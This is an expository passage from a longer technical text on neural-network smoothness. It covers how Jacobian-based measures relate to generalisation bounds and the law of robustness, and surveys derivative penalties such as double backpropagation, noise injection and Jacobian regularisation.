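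A trained network's smoothness varies across input space. Novak and colleagues took a network that classified every MNIST training image correctly and followed it along closed loops through input space, some passing through three training digits and others placed at random. Both the Jacobian norm and the number of transitions dropped sharply as a loop approached a training digit. LeJeune and colleagues measured a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters across the whole image) and found a rugosity of about 0.0000000015 at its CIFAR-10 training images and 0.10 at test images, although its Jacobian norm was 102 at both.

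The region in which to measure slopes should therefore depend on the question. Average test error depends only on inputs that the data source produces, so it is natural to measure at held-out examples. A guarantee that no small disturbance can change a prediction depends on the steepest slope anywhere in a neighbourhood of each input. A global upper bound on the slope covers both cases, but for a deep network it may exceed the slopes near the data by dozens of orders of magnitude.

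## Why smooth functions should generalise

A smoothness measure depends only on the function, whereas test error also depends on the data and the true rule that produced the labels. Several mathematical arguments link smoothness to test error, and each relies on an assumption about the data or the true rule. Most also give a numerical guarantee, but it is often too weak to be useful for the networks people train.

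### The distance to the nearest training point

Suppose the labels contain no noise, the true function g has Lipschitz constant L, and a network f with Lipschitz constant L′ fits every training example exactly. Take a new input x, and let xᵢ be the nearest training input, at distance r. The error at x is at most the sum of three parts:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(xᵢ)| + |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| + |g(xᵢ) − g(x)|

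Over a distance r, f can change by at most L′r and g by at most Lr. The middle part is zero, because f and g agree at every training point. Therefore

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ (L + L′) r

With 100 evenly spaced training points on the interval from 0 to 1, every input can be within 0.005 of a training point. If both constants are 1, the error is then at most 0.01 everywhere.

This is the extra assumption needed to exclude Litman and Guo's hidden bump. A bump that adds h to the prediction at distance r from the nearest training point must have a slope of at least h/r somewhere, so a limit on L′ limits the bump's height. The derivation uses only the slopes between xᵢ and x, so a network that is steep far from the data can still satisfy a local version of the bound.

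If L is known, one can do better than an arbitrary smooth fit. Each training example (xₖ, yₖ) confines g(x) to the range from yₖ − L‖x − xₖ‖ to yₖ + L‖x − xₖ‖. The range from the nearest example is at most 2Lr wide, so the overlap of all the ranges is too. The midpoint of the overlap is wrong by at most Lr, half the error bound for an arbitrary fit with L′ = L. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, show that a ReLU network can compute this midpoint exactly, without training, using a number of nonzero weights proportional to the number of examples N. In d dimensions, the network's worst error shrinks like N^(−1/d), which is very slow when d is large.

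Label noise weakens the argument. If the label at xᵢ contains an error eᵢ, an exact fit reproduces it, and the bound becomes (L + L′)r + |eᵢ|. More data reduce r but not eᵢ. Hong and colleagues point out that when the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest error grows without limit as N grows, so an exact fit can never become accurate everywhere. They therefore average the labels before applying the midpoint formula, using roughly 1/ε² labels from within a distance ε/2 of each reference point to reach an accuracy of about ε. The number of examples needed then grows like 1/ε^(s+2), where s acts as the data's dimension.

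For high-dimensional data, the nearest-point bound is usually uninformative. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, note that random points on a sphere of radius 1 in many dimensions are almost always at least 1 apart, unless their number is enormous. With L = L′ = 1, the bound on the error at a new point is then at least 2, which is already the largest possible error if the outputs lie between −1 and 1.

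### Dividing the inputs into cells

Average test error does not require accuracy at every input. Xu and Mannor built a bound on this observation, which Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, restate and apply to networks. Divide the space of all labelled examples into K cells. A learning algorithm is (K, ε)-robust if, whenever a training example and any other example share a cell, their losses differ by at most ε. If no loss exceeds M and there are m training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ the generalisation gap is at most

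ε + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / m)

The gap has two sources. Losses may vary within a cell, which contributes at most ε, and the training set may contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others, which the square root term bounds. With 100 cells, 60,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, that term is about 0.05. With 100,000 cells, it exceeds 1, which makes the bound useless because an error rate can't exceed 1.

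Smoothness allows the cells to be large. The input margin of a training example is the distance one can move from it in any direction before the predicted class changes. If every training example has an input margin above γ, we can cover the inputs with balls of radius γ/2 and form the cells by splitting each ball by true class. Two inputs in the same cell are at most γ apart, so if one is a training example, the classifier gives both the same class. They also have the same true class, so their losses are equal and ε is zero. The number of cells K is the number of classes times the number of balls.

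The Jacobian gives a lower bound on the input margin. If its spectral norm is at most s around a training example, the difference between two class scores has a slope of at most √2·s. The prediction therefore stays the same within a distance of q/(√2·s) if the score for the right class leads by q. For example, a lead of 5 and a spectral norm of 10 give an input margin of at least 0.35. Sokolić and colleagues conclude that the generalisation gap stays bounded whatever the network's depth and width, if the Jacobian's spectral norm is bounded near the training examples. This condition is much weaker than a limit on the product of all the layers' spectral norms.

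The bound is weak because covering the data takes so many balls. Published estimates put the intrinsic dimension of the 60,000 MNIST training digits, the number of directions in which they vary, slightly above 10. Suppose that (C/ρ)¹⁰ balls of radius ρ cover them, so that a single ball of radius C would be enough. With ten classes, and leaving out the δ term, the bound falls below 1 only if there are fewer than about 4,300 balls. That requires ρ > 0.43C, or an input margin above 0.87C. Every training digit would then have to keep its predicted class when changed by most of the radius of the whole dataset, which is implausible for a 4 that resembles a 9. The bound also depends on the smallest input margin in the training set, so one ambiguous digit is enough to make it useless.

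### Dividing the slope by the margin

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, count functions instead of cells. Their bound uses the margin between class scores instead of the input margin. For a ReLU network with n training examples of typical length B, the probability of misclassifying a new example is, up to constants, logarithms and a small term for bad luck in sampling, at most

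(share of training examples with margin below γ) + B·R / (γ√n)

The spectral complexity R is the product of the layers' spectral norms sᵢ, multiplied by a correction factor, (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2), where bᵢ is the sum of the lengths of the input-weight vectors of all the units in layer i. The bound holds for every γ at once, so one can choose the γ that makes it lowest.

The proof shows where the product and the margin come from. It replaces the count of mistakes with a ramp loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 when the margin exceeds γ, and falls in a straight line in between. It then bounds how well networks of limited spectral complexity could match random labels on the training inputs, a quantity called Rademacher complexity. The bound uses a finite list of networks, built so that every network in the class gives nearly the same scores on the training inputs as one on the list. Rounding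 the weights of one layer introduces a small error, and each later layer can magnify that error by at most its spectral norm. Networks with a large product therefore need finer rounding and a longer list. The ramp loss has slope 1/γ, so a larger margin allows coarser rounding.

Dividing by γ makes the bound insensitive to the scale of the scores. Doubling the last layer's weights doubles its spectral norm and therefore R. It also doubles every margin, so the share of training examples above a threshold of 2γ is the same as the share previously above γ. With both R and γ doubled, R/γ stays the same.

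Using the margin without the norms does not work either. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) considers a bound that contains 1/γ but not the product of norms. If a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its weights by a large constant makes all its margins arbitrarily large. The bound then shrinks towards zero, although the classifier is the same and may have memorised random labels. Bartlett and colleagues needed both quantities to distinguish AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 with true labels from AlexNet trained with random labels. The raw margins looked similar, but after division by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels.

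At realistic sizes the bound is far from informative. For AlexNet, Scaman and Virmaux's product is 36 million. The network has eight layers, and each ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is at least 1, so the correction factor is at least 8^(3/2), about 23. For the ImageNet training set, √n is about 1,100, which makes R/√n at least 740,000. Even without the constants and logarithms, the bound is below 1 only if the margin is more than 740,000 times the length of a typical image, and no ordinary classifier has scores that large.

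Bartlett and colleagues also proved that any bound covering all networks with a given product must grow with that product, because some of these networks behave like linear functions and reach the slope that the product allows. A tighter bound has to use more information about the particular network. *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (2019) does this with the all-layer margin, which measures how much one must disturb the network's layers together to change a prediction. For networks with smooth activation functions and zero training error, the resulting bound depends on the lengths of the hidden-layer outputs and the Jacobians between layers, both measured at the training examples.

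### Can an average slope replace the steepest one?

Geometric complexity is an average over the data and is much smaller than the squared product of norms, so a bound based on it would be attractive. Munn, Dherin and Gonzalvo (2023), in *A Margin-based Multiclass Generalization Bound via Geometric Complexity*, proposed one. For two classes with labels −1 and 1, and m training examples, they bound the test error by

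(share of training examples with margin below γ) + 12√π·C / (γm) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2m))

Here C = a + √(ρG/δ), where G limits the geometric complexity over the whole data distribution and a limits the average output. Doubling the scores doubles both C and γ, so this bound also handles scale correctly. The constant ρ comes from the Poincaré inequality, an assumption that the variance of any function over the data is at most ρ times its average squared slope. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy it, but data in two separate clusters do not, because a function can be flat on each cluster and take different values on the two.

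The first part of the argument is correct. A small G implies a small variance, so most outputs lie in an interval from −C to C, and C/ε pieces of length 2ε cover that interval. But the next step requires a list that covers the outputs at all m training examples together. If each output could fall in any of the C/ε pieces, there would be (C/ε)^m combinations, and the proof allows for only C/ε. It therefore doesn't limit how many different ways the functions can label the training set.

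A counterexample shows that the theorem is false as stated. Give 10,000 points random labels, and let f be a sum of narrow bumps, one at each point, with height 1 or −1 to match the label. A bump of width w has a squared slope of about 1/w² over a share of the data of order w^d, so it adds about w^(d−2) to the geometric complexity. With three or more input dimensions, both this contribution and the average output approach zero as the bumps narrow. For γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the bound then approaches 0.04, although the true error is at least one half. Bubeck and Sellke note more generally that a function can fit noise exactly with an exponentially small average squared gradient.

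Low geometric complexity may still accompany low test error in networks that ordinary training produces, since training does not have to find functions made of narrow bumps. Munn and colleagues also relate the average over the distribution to the average over the training set, which people can compute. The conversion adds a term proportional to the Lipschitz constant, so the result again depends on the function's steepest slope.

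### Noise makes a fit steep

If two training points a distance e apart have labels 0 and 1, any exact fit must have a slope of at least 1/e somewhere between them. Suppose 1,000 points are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and their labels are coin flips. The true average label is ½ everywhere, with zero slope, but an exact fit needs a slope of about 1,000 wherever neighbouring labels differ. A limit on the slope therefore stops the network from fitting the noise but still lets it learn a slowly varying rule.

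With more dimensions, n points can be about n^(−1/d) apart, so the required slope is only about n^(1/d). Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound of this order for arbitrary interpolating functions. For a million points, n^(1/d) is about 4 in ten dimensions and 1.01 in a thousand. In a thousand dimensions, a smooth function can fit almost any labels. On the unit sphere, where random points are at least 1 apart, Bubeck and Sellke give one explicitly:

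f(x) = Σ yᵢ g(‖x − xᵢ‖)

where g falls smoothly from 1 at distance 0 to 0 at distance 1. But this function has to store every training input and label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers.

Bubeck and Sellke proved that this cost is essentially unavoidable. Let σ² be the variance of the label noise. Any function from a class with p parameters whose training error is below σ² by at least ε must, with high probability, have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

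(ε/σ) √(nd/p)

up to constants and logarithms. They call this result a universal law of robustness. The following table leaves out the factor ε/σ as well, and uses n = 100,000 examples with d = 1,000 inputs, scaled so that each example has a length of about 1.

| Parameters p | Lipschitz constant must be at least about |
|---|---|
| 100,000 (equal to n) | 32 |
| 1 million | 10 |
| 10 million | 3.2 |
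| 100 million (equal to nd) | 1 |

Roughly n parameters are enough to satisfy n equations, but a smooth solution needs about d times as many.

The proof depends on a property of high-dimensional data that Bubeck and Sellke call isoperimetry. A function with Lipschitz constant L barely varies over such data. Its output differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2 exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. With d = 1,000 and c = L = 1, the probability of a difference of 0.2 or more is about four in a billion. Suppose the labels are random and equal to −1 or 1. To fit them, a fixed function must be far from its average at a large share of the inputs. Leaving out constants, the probability of this is about exp(−d/L²) for each input and exp(−nd/L²) for the whole training set. The probability that any of N candidate functions fits is therefore at most N exp(−nd/L²),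 which is tiny unless ln N is at least about nd/L². A class with p parameters behaves like a list of N functions where ln N is about p, up to logarithms. So p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

Isoperimetry holds for normal distributions and for uniform distributions on spheres and cubes, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions. Wu and colleagues show that for arbitrary bounded data the lower bound falls to about √(n/p), so the factor d depends on the input distribution. The law also requires noise, since without it a smooth, perfectly accurate function might already belong to the class, and it requires parameters of limited size, because a single unlimited parameter could, in principle, index all the functions one might want.

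The numbers in the table illustrate how the bound scales and are not guarantees. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants. For the table's first row, with ε = 0.5, c = 1 and the smallest logarithm the formula allows, it guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at least about 0.014, roughly 2,000 times smaller than the 32 in the table.

Peter's main result extends the law to data in which extreme values are more common than in a normal distribution, such as independent inputs that each follow a Laplace distribution. The same bound holds if the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithm, is at most about 61 times the number of examples. For larger networks his lower bound is weaker, and it requires only about n√d parameters for a Lipschitz constant near 1, instead of about nd. In the example above, that is about 3 million instead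 of 100 million. Peter shows that the weaker bound is the best possible for some data, but his proof covers only networks whose size is more than 268 million times n.

Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with experiments by Madry and colleagues, who trained MNIST networks of different sizes to resist small, deliberate disturbances. Accuracy under such disturbances jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. Assuming an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts 1 million to 10 million parameters, while counting equations would predict on the order of 10,000. For the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images, the law suggests 10 billion to 100 billion parameters, while networks trained for robustness had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call this comparison highly speculative, because neither the effective dimension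 nor the noise level of real images is known.

Size alone is also not enough to make a network smooth. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which random-features models (networks whose first layer keeps its random starting values) remain sensitive to small changes in their input, however large the models become.

### From fitting noise to test error

The law concerns training data, but the same proof also bounds the generalisation gap. For functions with Lipschitz constant L from a class with p parameters, the gap is at most about L√(p/(nd)), plus terms that do not depend on p. The usual bound for p parameters is about √(p/n), so isoperimetry improves it by a factor of √d/L. With L = 1, n = 100,000, d = 1,000 and a million parameters, the new bound is 0.1, while the usual one is 3.2, which is useless. At 100 million parameters the new bound reaches 1. Smooth functions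 therefore have a guarantee until the network reaches about the size where fitting noise smoothly becomes possible.

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, suggested a similar explanation for double descent, in which test error falls as networks grow, rises when they become just large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. In their view, a network at the peak can fit the data but not smoothly, while a larger one can do both. This is a conjecture, but the law gives it some support, because the slope needed to fit noisy data is highest when p is close to n and falls as p grows.

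A smooth fit to noise still has a large gap. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider an adversary who may move every input by a distance of up to ρ. If a function with Lipschitz constant L has a squared training error T, the adversary can raise it to at most (√T + Lρ)². But the test error is at least σ², with or without an adversary, because nothing can predict fresh noise. The gap under attack is therefore at least

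σ² − (√T + Lρ)²

With σ² = 0.25, an exact fit, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the adversarial training error is at most 0.01 and the gap is at least 0.24. Here smoothness keeps the training error low around each training point, which makes the gap under attack larger. More and colleagues also find that the logarithm of the number of clearly different functions with a given Lipschitz constant can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, d.

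### Smoothness as a prior belief

All of these arguments work best when the true rule is smooth. Novak and colleagues defend that assumption for images with a Bayesian argument. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a class of models after seeing the data is proportional to its prior probability times its evidence, which is the average probability the class gives to the data. A class with more parameters can fit more datasets, so it has to spread its probability more thinly, and the usual conclusion is to prefer fewer parameters. But in Novak and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the network that generalised best had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest one that could fit the training data.

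They suggest classifying functions by their sensitivity to the input instead, and giving the less sensitive ones a higher prior probability. It is much easier to justify the belief that a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a slight change to its pixels than to say how many parameters the true rule for recognising dogs should have. This belief concerns inputs near the data. Novak and colleagues give the example of x³ sin(x), which seems much more complicated than x but is almost constant between −0.01 and 0.01.

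To state the belief as a distance, suppose any two images of different classes are at least r apart. Then the midpoint formula described above, with labels −1 and 1, gives a function that classifies every image correctly and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2/r. If r is 5, a slope of 0.4 is enough. The nearest-point bound then applies with L = 0.4, and a network much steeper than this near the data is steeper than the task requires.

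Novak and colleagues warn against extending the belief to tasks such as weather forecasting. Small differences in today's atmosphere can grow into large differences in the weather two weeks later, so the true function is steep. L is then large in the nearest-point bound, so reducing L′ cannot make the total small. A strong roughness penalty would remove real variation, just as the smoothing spline flattens a genuine fast wave.

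The belief can also fail for images if distance is measured badly. Rosca and colleagues observe that a constant function is very smooth but useless, and a network can be too insensitive to changes that matter for its task. Adding a short stroke turns a 3 into an 8 but changes few pixels, whereas shifting the whole digit sideways changes many pixels but not its class. Limiting the Lipschitz constant with respect to ordinary pixel distance restricts the network's response to the stroke more than to the shift. Rosca and colleagues therefore argue that a useful definition of smoothness must take the data and the task into account.

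## Penalties on derivatives at the training points

If the true rule changes slowly near typical inputs, it makes sense to prefer networks that do the same, and training can include that preference. The smoothing spline does so by adding λ∫f″² to the misfit. Nobody can compute such an integral for a function of thousands of inputs, so the usual penalty for a network is an average over the training examples:

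average loss + λ × average of ‖J(x)‖²

Here ‖J(x)‖ is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian at the training input x, and λ has the same role as in the spline. If the outputs are class scores, the second average is the geometric complexity. Most related penalties also evaluate derivatives only at the training points, so they don't directly control the function elsewhere.

### The penalties of the 1990s

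Training uses a backward pass to compute the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, applying the chain rule from the output towards the input. One more step gives the derivative with respect to the input. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, added a term based on the Jacobian to the training objective, so that small changes to the image of a character would change the output little. They reported better generalisation. Minimising such a term takes a second backward pass through the calculations of the first, hence the title of their journal paper, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992).

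In *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) describe the double backpropagation penalty as the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. They note that Drucker and Le Cun had to work out the derivatives by hand and could test only networks with two hidden layers. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, they show that this gradient is Jᵀ(p − y), where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and y has a one for the right class and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, its squared length is (1 − q)² times the squared slope of the difference between the scores, where q is the probability of the right class. The factor (1 − q)² is 0.25 at q = 0.5 but only 0.0004 at q = 0.98, so double backpropagation hardly restrains the slope at examples that the network already classifies correctly with confidence.

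Bishop (1992), in *Curvature-Driven Smoothing in Backpropagation Neural Networks*, proposed an error measure that depends on the network's function and its derivatives, with a single number to control its strength. Moody and Rögnvaldsson (1996), in *Smoothing Regularizers for Projective Basis Function Networks*, wanted to penalise the integral of the squared mth derivative without computing it. They considered two-layer networks f(x) = Σ uⱼ g(vⱼ·x + bⱼ), where g is a smooth function such as tanh. The square of a sum of N terms is at most N times the sum of their squares, and differentiating a unit m times multiplies it by up to ‖vⱼ‖ᵐ. The squared mth derivative is therefore at most a constant times

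Σ uⱼ² ‖vⱼ‖²ᵐ

This local penalty suits smoothness near chosen points. For smoothness over a wide region, the exponent is 2m − 1, because a steeper unit bends over a proportionally narrower strip. Both forms depend only on the weights.

They tested the penalties on the product x₁x₂, using 20, 40 or 100 training points at three noise levels, and compared test errors with those from weight decay, either including or excluding the biases. The local penalty with m = 2 had significantly lower error than weight decay in all 18 comparisons, whereas the global penalty with m = 1 had significantly higher error in 15. The product is a difference of two squares, and a pair of tanh units can approximate a square closely only if the input weights v shrink towards zero while the output weights u grow like 1/v². The local penalty u²v²ᵐ then grows without limit for m = 1, stays constant for m = 2 and shrinks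 for m = 3. The sum of squared weights also grows without limit, so weight decay works against a good fit. On a one-dimensional bump, the smoothing penalties did better than weight decay when the data were noisy, but most of the advantage disappeared when weight decay excluded the biases.

### What noise on the inputs does

Another way to discourage steep functions is to add fresh random noise to each input every time the network trains on it. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, connected this practice to a penalty on slopes. Take a network with one output, let r = f(x) − y be its error on an example, and let ξ be a noise vector whose entries are independent, with mean zero and variance s². For small noise,

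f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + ξ·∇f + ½ ξᵀHξ

where ∇f is the gradient and H the matrix of second derivatives at x. Subtracting y and squaring gives

r² + 2r ξ·∇f + (ξ·∇f)² + r ξᵀHξ

plus terms of third order and higher. Averaging over the noise removes the second term, because ξ has mean zero. The entries of ξ are independent, so the third term becomes s²‖∇f‖², and ξᵀHξ becomes s² times the sum of the pure second derivatives, which is the Laplacian Δf. The average squared error with noisy inputs is therefore

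r² + s²‖∇f‖² + s² r Δf

up to smaller terms. For f(x) = x² and normally distributed noise, the exact answer is r² + 4s²x² + 2s²r + 3s⁴, which agrees with the formula apart from the last, much smaller term. (Bishop's paper prints the Laplacian term with an extra factor of one half.)

The Laplacian term is zero if the function is linear or the network fits the example exactly. It is also zero inside a linear piece of a ReLU network if the noise is too small to reach a kink. Bishop treated a more general case by averaging over all the labels that could occur at the same input x, which makes r the difference between f(x) and the mean label there. With plenty of data and a flexible enough network, that difference is of order s² at the best fit, so the whole term is of order s⁴. Bishop concluded that one can drop the term and minimise the ordinary error plus the penalty s²‖∇f‖², which is never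 negative and needs only first derivatives.

Dropping the Laplacian term does change the solution, though. The term is negligible at the best fit, but its rate of change there is not, and this shifts the minimum. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy (Jittered) Input*, showed that training with noisy inputs amounts to fitting the true function blurred with the noise distribution. If the inputs are evenly spread, blurring with normal noise multiplies a wave of frequency w by exp(−s²w²/2). The gradient penalty alone multiplies it by 1/(1 + s²w²), by the same calculation as for the smoothing spline. With s = 0.1 and w = 3, the factors are 0.956 and 0.917, so the penalty removes almost twice as much of the wave. Halving the penalty to (s²/2)‖∇f‖² gives 0.957, almost the same as the noise. Since people choose λ by trial, the factor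 of two matters little in practice.

For a classifier with two classes, Bishop's penalty for cross-entropy divides the squared gradient of the probability p by p(1 − p). If p comes from a score a through the softmax, this equals p(1 − p)‖∇a‖². The factor p(1 − p) is largest on the boundary between the classes, where p = 1/2, so training with noise, like double backpropagation, mainly flattens the function where p is close to 1/2.

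### Estimating the Jacobian from one random direction

The exact Jacobian penalty takes one backward pass per example for each of the C classes, which is impractical with 1,000 classes. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, replaced the C passes with a random sample. Draw a vector v of length one in a random direction in the space of outputs, and compute the gradient of v·f(x) with respect to x. This takes one backward pass and gives vᵀJ. Every direction is equally likely, so the average of vvᵀ is the identity matrix divided by C, and therefore

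‖J‖² = C × average of ‖vᵀJ‖²

Suppose a network with two inputs and two outputs has the Jacobian rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so ‖J‖² = 10. If v = (cos θ, sin θ), the estimate is 2(9 cos²θ + sin²θ), which ranges from 2 to 18 and averages exactly 10 over all θ. Training averages these crude estimates over a batch of examples, which reduces the error in inverse proportion to the square root of the batch size. With batches of 100, Hoffman and colleagues found that one direction per example gave almost the same accuracy and Jacobian norm as the exact calculation. Training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as training without it for a small MNIST network, and about twice as long for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

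Varga and colleagues used the same estimate with normally distributed directions. Sokolić and colleagues had penalised the slopes of the probabilities, but Varga and colleagues preferred to penalise the slopes of the scores because the softmax shrinks the derivatives that training relies on. They also pointed out that in a ReLU network the Jacobian is constant on each linear piece, so a small change in a bias does not alter it. The penalty's gradient therefore adjusts only the weights.

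### Effects on test accuracy

Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with different numbers of examples. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the Jacobian norm for the full training set in the last column. Dropout switches off random units during training.

| Training | 1 per class | 10 per class | 30 per class | All 60,000 | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
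| No regularisation | 49.2 | 83.3 | 90.4 | 98.9 | 32.9 |
| Weight decay | 49.9 | 84.3 | 91.2 | 99.2 | 4.6 |
| Dropout | 49.7 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 98.6 | 21.5 |
| Jacobian penalty | 49.3 | 84.5 | 91.3 | 99.0 | 1.1 |
| All three | 51.7 | 86.3 | 92.7 | 99.1 | 1.2 |

With the full training set, the penalty made the network 30 times less steep and raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. Weight decay gave higher accuracy, although its network was four times as steep as the penalised one. With 10 or 30 examples per class, the penalty added about one point, which is only slightly more than the uncertainty. Part of the drop in steepness may come from a simple rescaling of the scores, which changes no predictions. Rescaling cannot explain the whole drop, because plots of random slices through the input space showed that the penalty pushed the boundaries between classes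 further from the data. Hoffman and colleagues mainly wanted resistance to disturbed inputs, and the penalty improved that greatly.

Varga and colleagues did aim to improve accuracy, and they reported consistent gains over carefully tuned baselines on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with the largest gains when training data were scarce. Double backpropagation did best on MNIST, and the random-direction penalty did best on reduced versions of CIFAR-10. Dherin and colleagues added geometric complexity to the objective for a fully connected network on MNIST and for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and found that test accuracy rose as they increased the penalty's weight. Results on small tabular datasets are mixed. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos (2026), in *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products*, trained networks with one or two hidden layers on six datasets of 150 to 260 examples. On four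 of the six, the network they selected using a validation set had no Jacobian penalty.

### Noise inside the network and layer-wise penalties

One can also add noise to the outputs of the hidden layers. In 2020, Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, extended the expansion above to this case. If the noise at layer k has variance σₖ² and the loss is half the squared error, the main effect is a penalty of

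½ Σ σₖ² ‖Jₖ‖²

where Jₖ is the Jacobian of the network's output with respect to the activations of layer k, and k = 0 is the input. The chain rule multiplies together the slopes of all later layers, so the slope of the last layer appears in every term of the sum and the slope of the first layer in only one. Noise therefore flattens the layers near the output most.

The squared slope of a wave grows as the square of its frequency, so this penalty also favours low frequencies, though less strongly than the spline penalty does. Camuto and colleagues trained six-layer ReLU networks on sums of ten sine waves, and those trained with noise learned lower-frequency functions. The targets did contain the high frequencies, so the experiment shows that training with noise favours low frequencies, but not that this is beneficial. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, networks trained with the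 derived penalty had nearly the same test loss throughout training as networks trained with actual noise.

A cheaper alternative is to penalise each layer's own Jacobian. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, averages the following quantity over the layers:

Σ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖²

where zᵢ is the input to unit i, φ′ the slope of the activation function there, and Wᵢ the unit's input weights. This is the squared Frobenius norm of the layer's Jacobian. In a ReLU network it is the sum of the squared input weights of the active units. Martnishn trained 960 small networks on eight datasets of images, text, tables and heart signals. Average test accuracy was 76.70% with this penalty, 76.55% with dropout, 76.43% with spectral normalisation, which limits each layer's spectral norm, 76.36% with a penalty on the loss gradient at the input, and 76.27% with no regularisation. The gain over no regularisation was statistically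 significant, but the differences from dropout and spectral normalisation were not. Martnishn attributes the largest gains to scarce data. The largest, 1.29 points over the average of the alternatives, came from 3,500 MNIST digits of which 40% had corrupted labels. On a set of 5,600 reviews, to which Martnishn added no artificial label noise, there was no gain, so a small training set does not guarantee one.

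### Data augmentation as a hidden curvature penalty

Data augmentation means training on altered copies of each example with the same label, for instance an image shifted by a few pixels. LeJeune and colleagues proved a bound that links it to curvature. For a ReLU network, the loss on the augmented data is at most the original loss plus several terms, one of which grows with the change in the Jacobian between an example and its altered copy. This change, averaged over small alterations, is a form of rugosity. Their tests compared networks with and without shifts of up to four pixels and mirror images:

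| Network and data | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Test rugosity without | Test rugosity with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, CIFAR-10 | 84.9 | 91.0 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 49.3 | 64.5 | 4.39 | 1.14 |
| Residual, SVHN | 93.9 | 94.1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 87.4 | 91.7 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 61.1 | 68.3 | 1.51 | 1.40 |

The residual networks became smoother and more accurate on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. But on SVHN rugosity fell ninefold while accuracy rose by only 0.2 points, and the convolutional networks gained 4 to 7 points with almost no change in rugosity.

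LeJeune and colleagues then penalised rugosity directly, without augmentation. The network became smoother and still fit the training data almost perfectly, but test accuracy did not rise, and heavier penalties lowered it. Low rugosity only limits how much larger the augmented loss can be. It does not give the network everything it would learn from augmentation. From a shifted photograph of a dog labelled "dog", the network can learn which changes leave the class the same, but it cannot learn this from a general penalty on bending.

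### Penalties along unwanted directions

If one knows which changes to the input should not affect the output, one can penalise the slope in those directions only, so that the network can stay sensitive to other changes. Varga and colleagues trace this idea to Tangent Prop, a 1991 method that penalises, for instance, the rate at which the output changes as the image starts to rotate.

*Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) penalises slopes along unwanted directions that nobody has specified in advance. These directions correspond to shortcuts, which are features such as background colour that predict the label in the training set but not elsewhere. The method trains an encoder to compress each image into a list of numbers, with each number encouraged to describe a separate property. It then adds noise to each number in proportion to the strength of that number's correlation with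 the label. Repeating Bishop's expansion gives a penalty on the slope along each number, weighted by the square of its correlation, plus a curvature term.

In a version of MNIST where the colour of the digit always matched the label during training, ordinary training reached 0.0% accuracy once the colours were reversed, and the method reached 70.3%. The ceiling was about 75% because a quarter of the labels had been flipped at random. Adding equal noise to every number did not help. For predicting blond hair in celebrity photographs, where gender was the shortcut, the method raised accuracy in the group with the lowest accuracy from 27.5% to 58.9%. The method assumes that whatever correlates most strongly with the label is the shortcut, so it can also suppress genuine features. When colour carried no information about the label, the method reached 68.8% on ordinary test data, against 74.4%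 for ordinary training.

### Curvature penalties for Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), every connection applies its own learned function of one variable, usually a spline, and the units only sum the results. One can therefore apply a spline penalty to each connection directly. Bagrow (2026), in *KANs need curvature*, penalises the squared second differences of each spline's coefficients, much as Whittaker penalised third differences of death rates, and adds a small term for a fixed smooth component. The standard KAN penalty depends only on the average size of each function's output, so it is the same for a smooth function and a wildly oscillating one of the same size.

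Bagrow compared the penalties on 14 physics formulas, with 1,024 noise-free training points for each. The curvature penalty produced the smoothest connections on all 14, often by a factor of five or more, but networks without a penalty had lower test error on nine of them. This is expected in theory, since noise-free data leave little for smoothing to remove. The penalty helped more when the splines had far more coefficients than they needed. With 200 grid intervals per connection and the L-BFGS optimiser, unpenalised training failed, with a typical error of about 0.5, while penalised training reached about 0.001.

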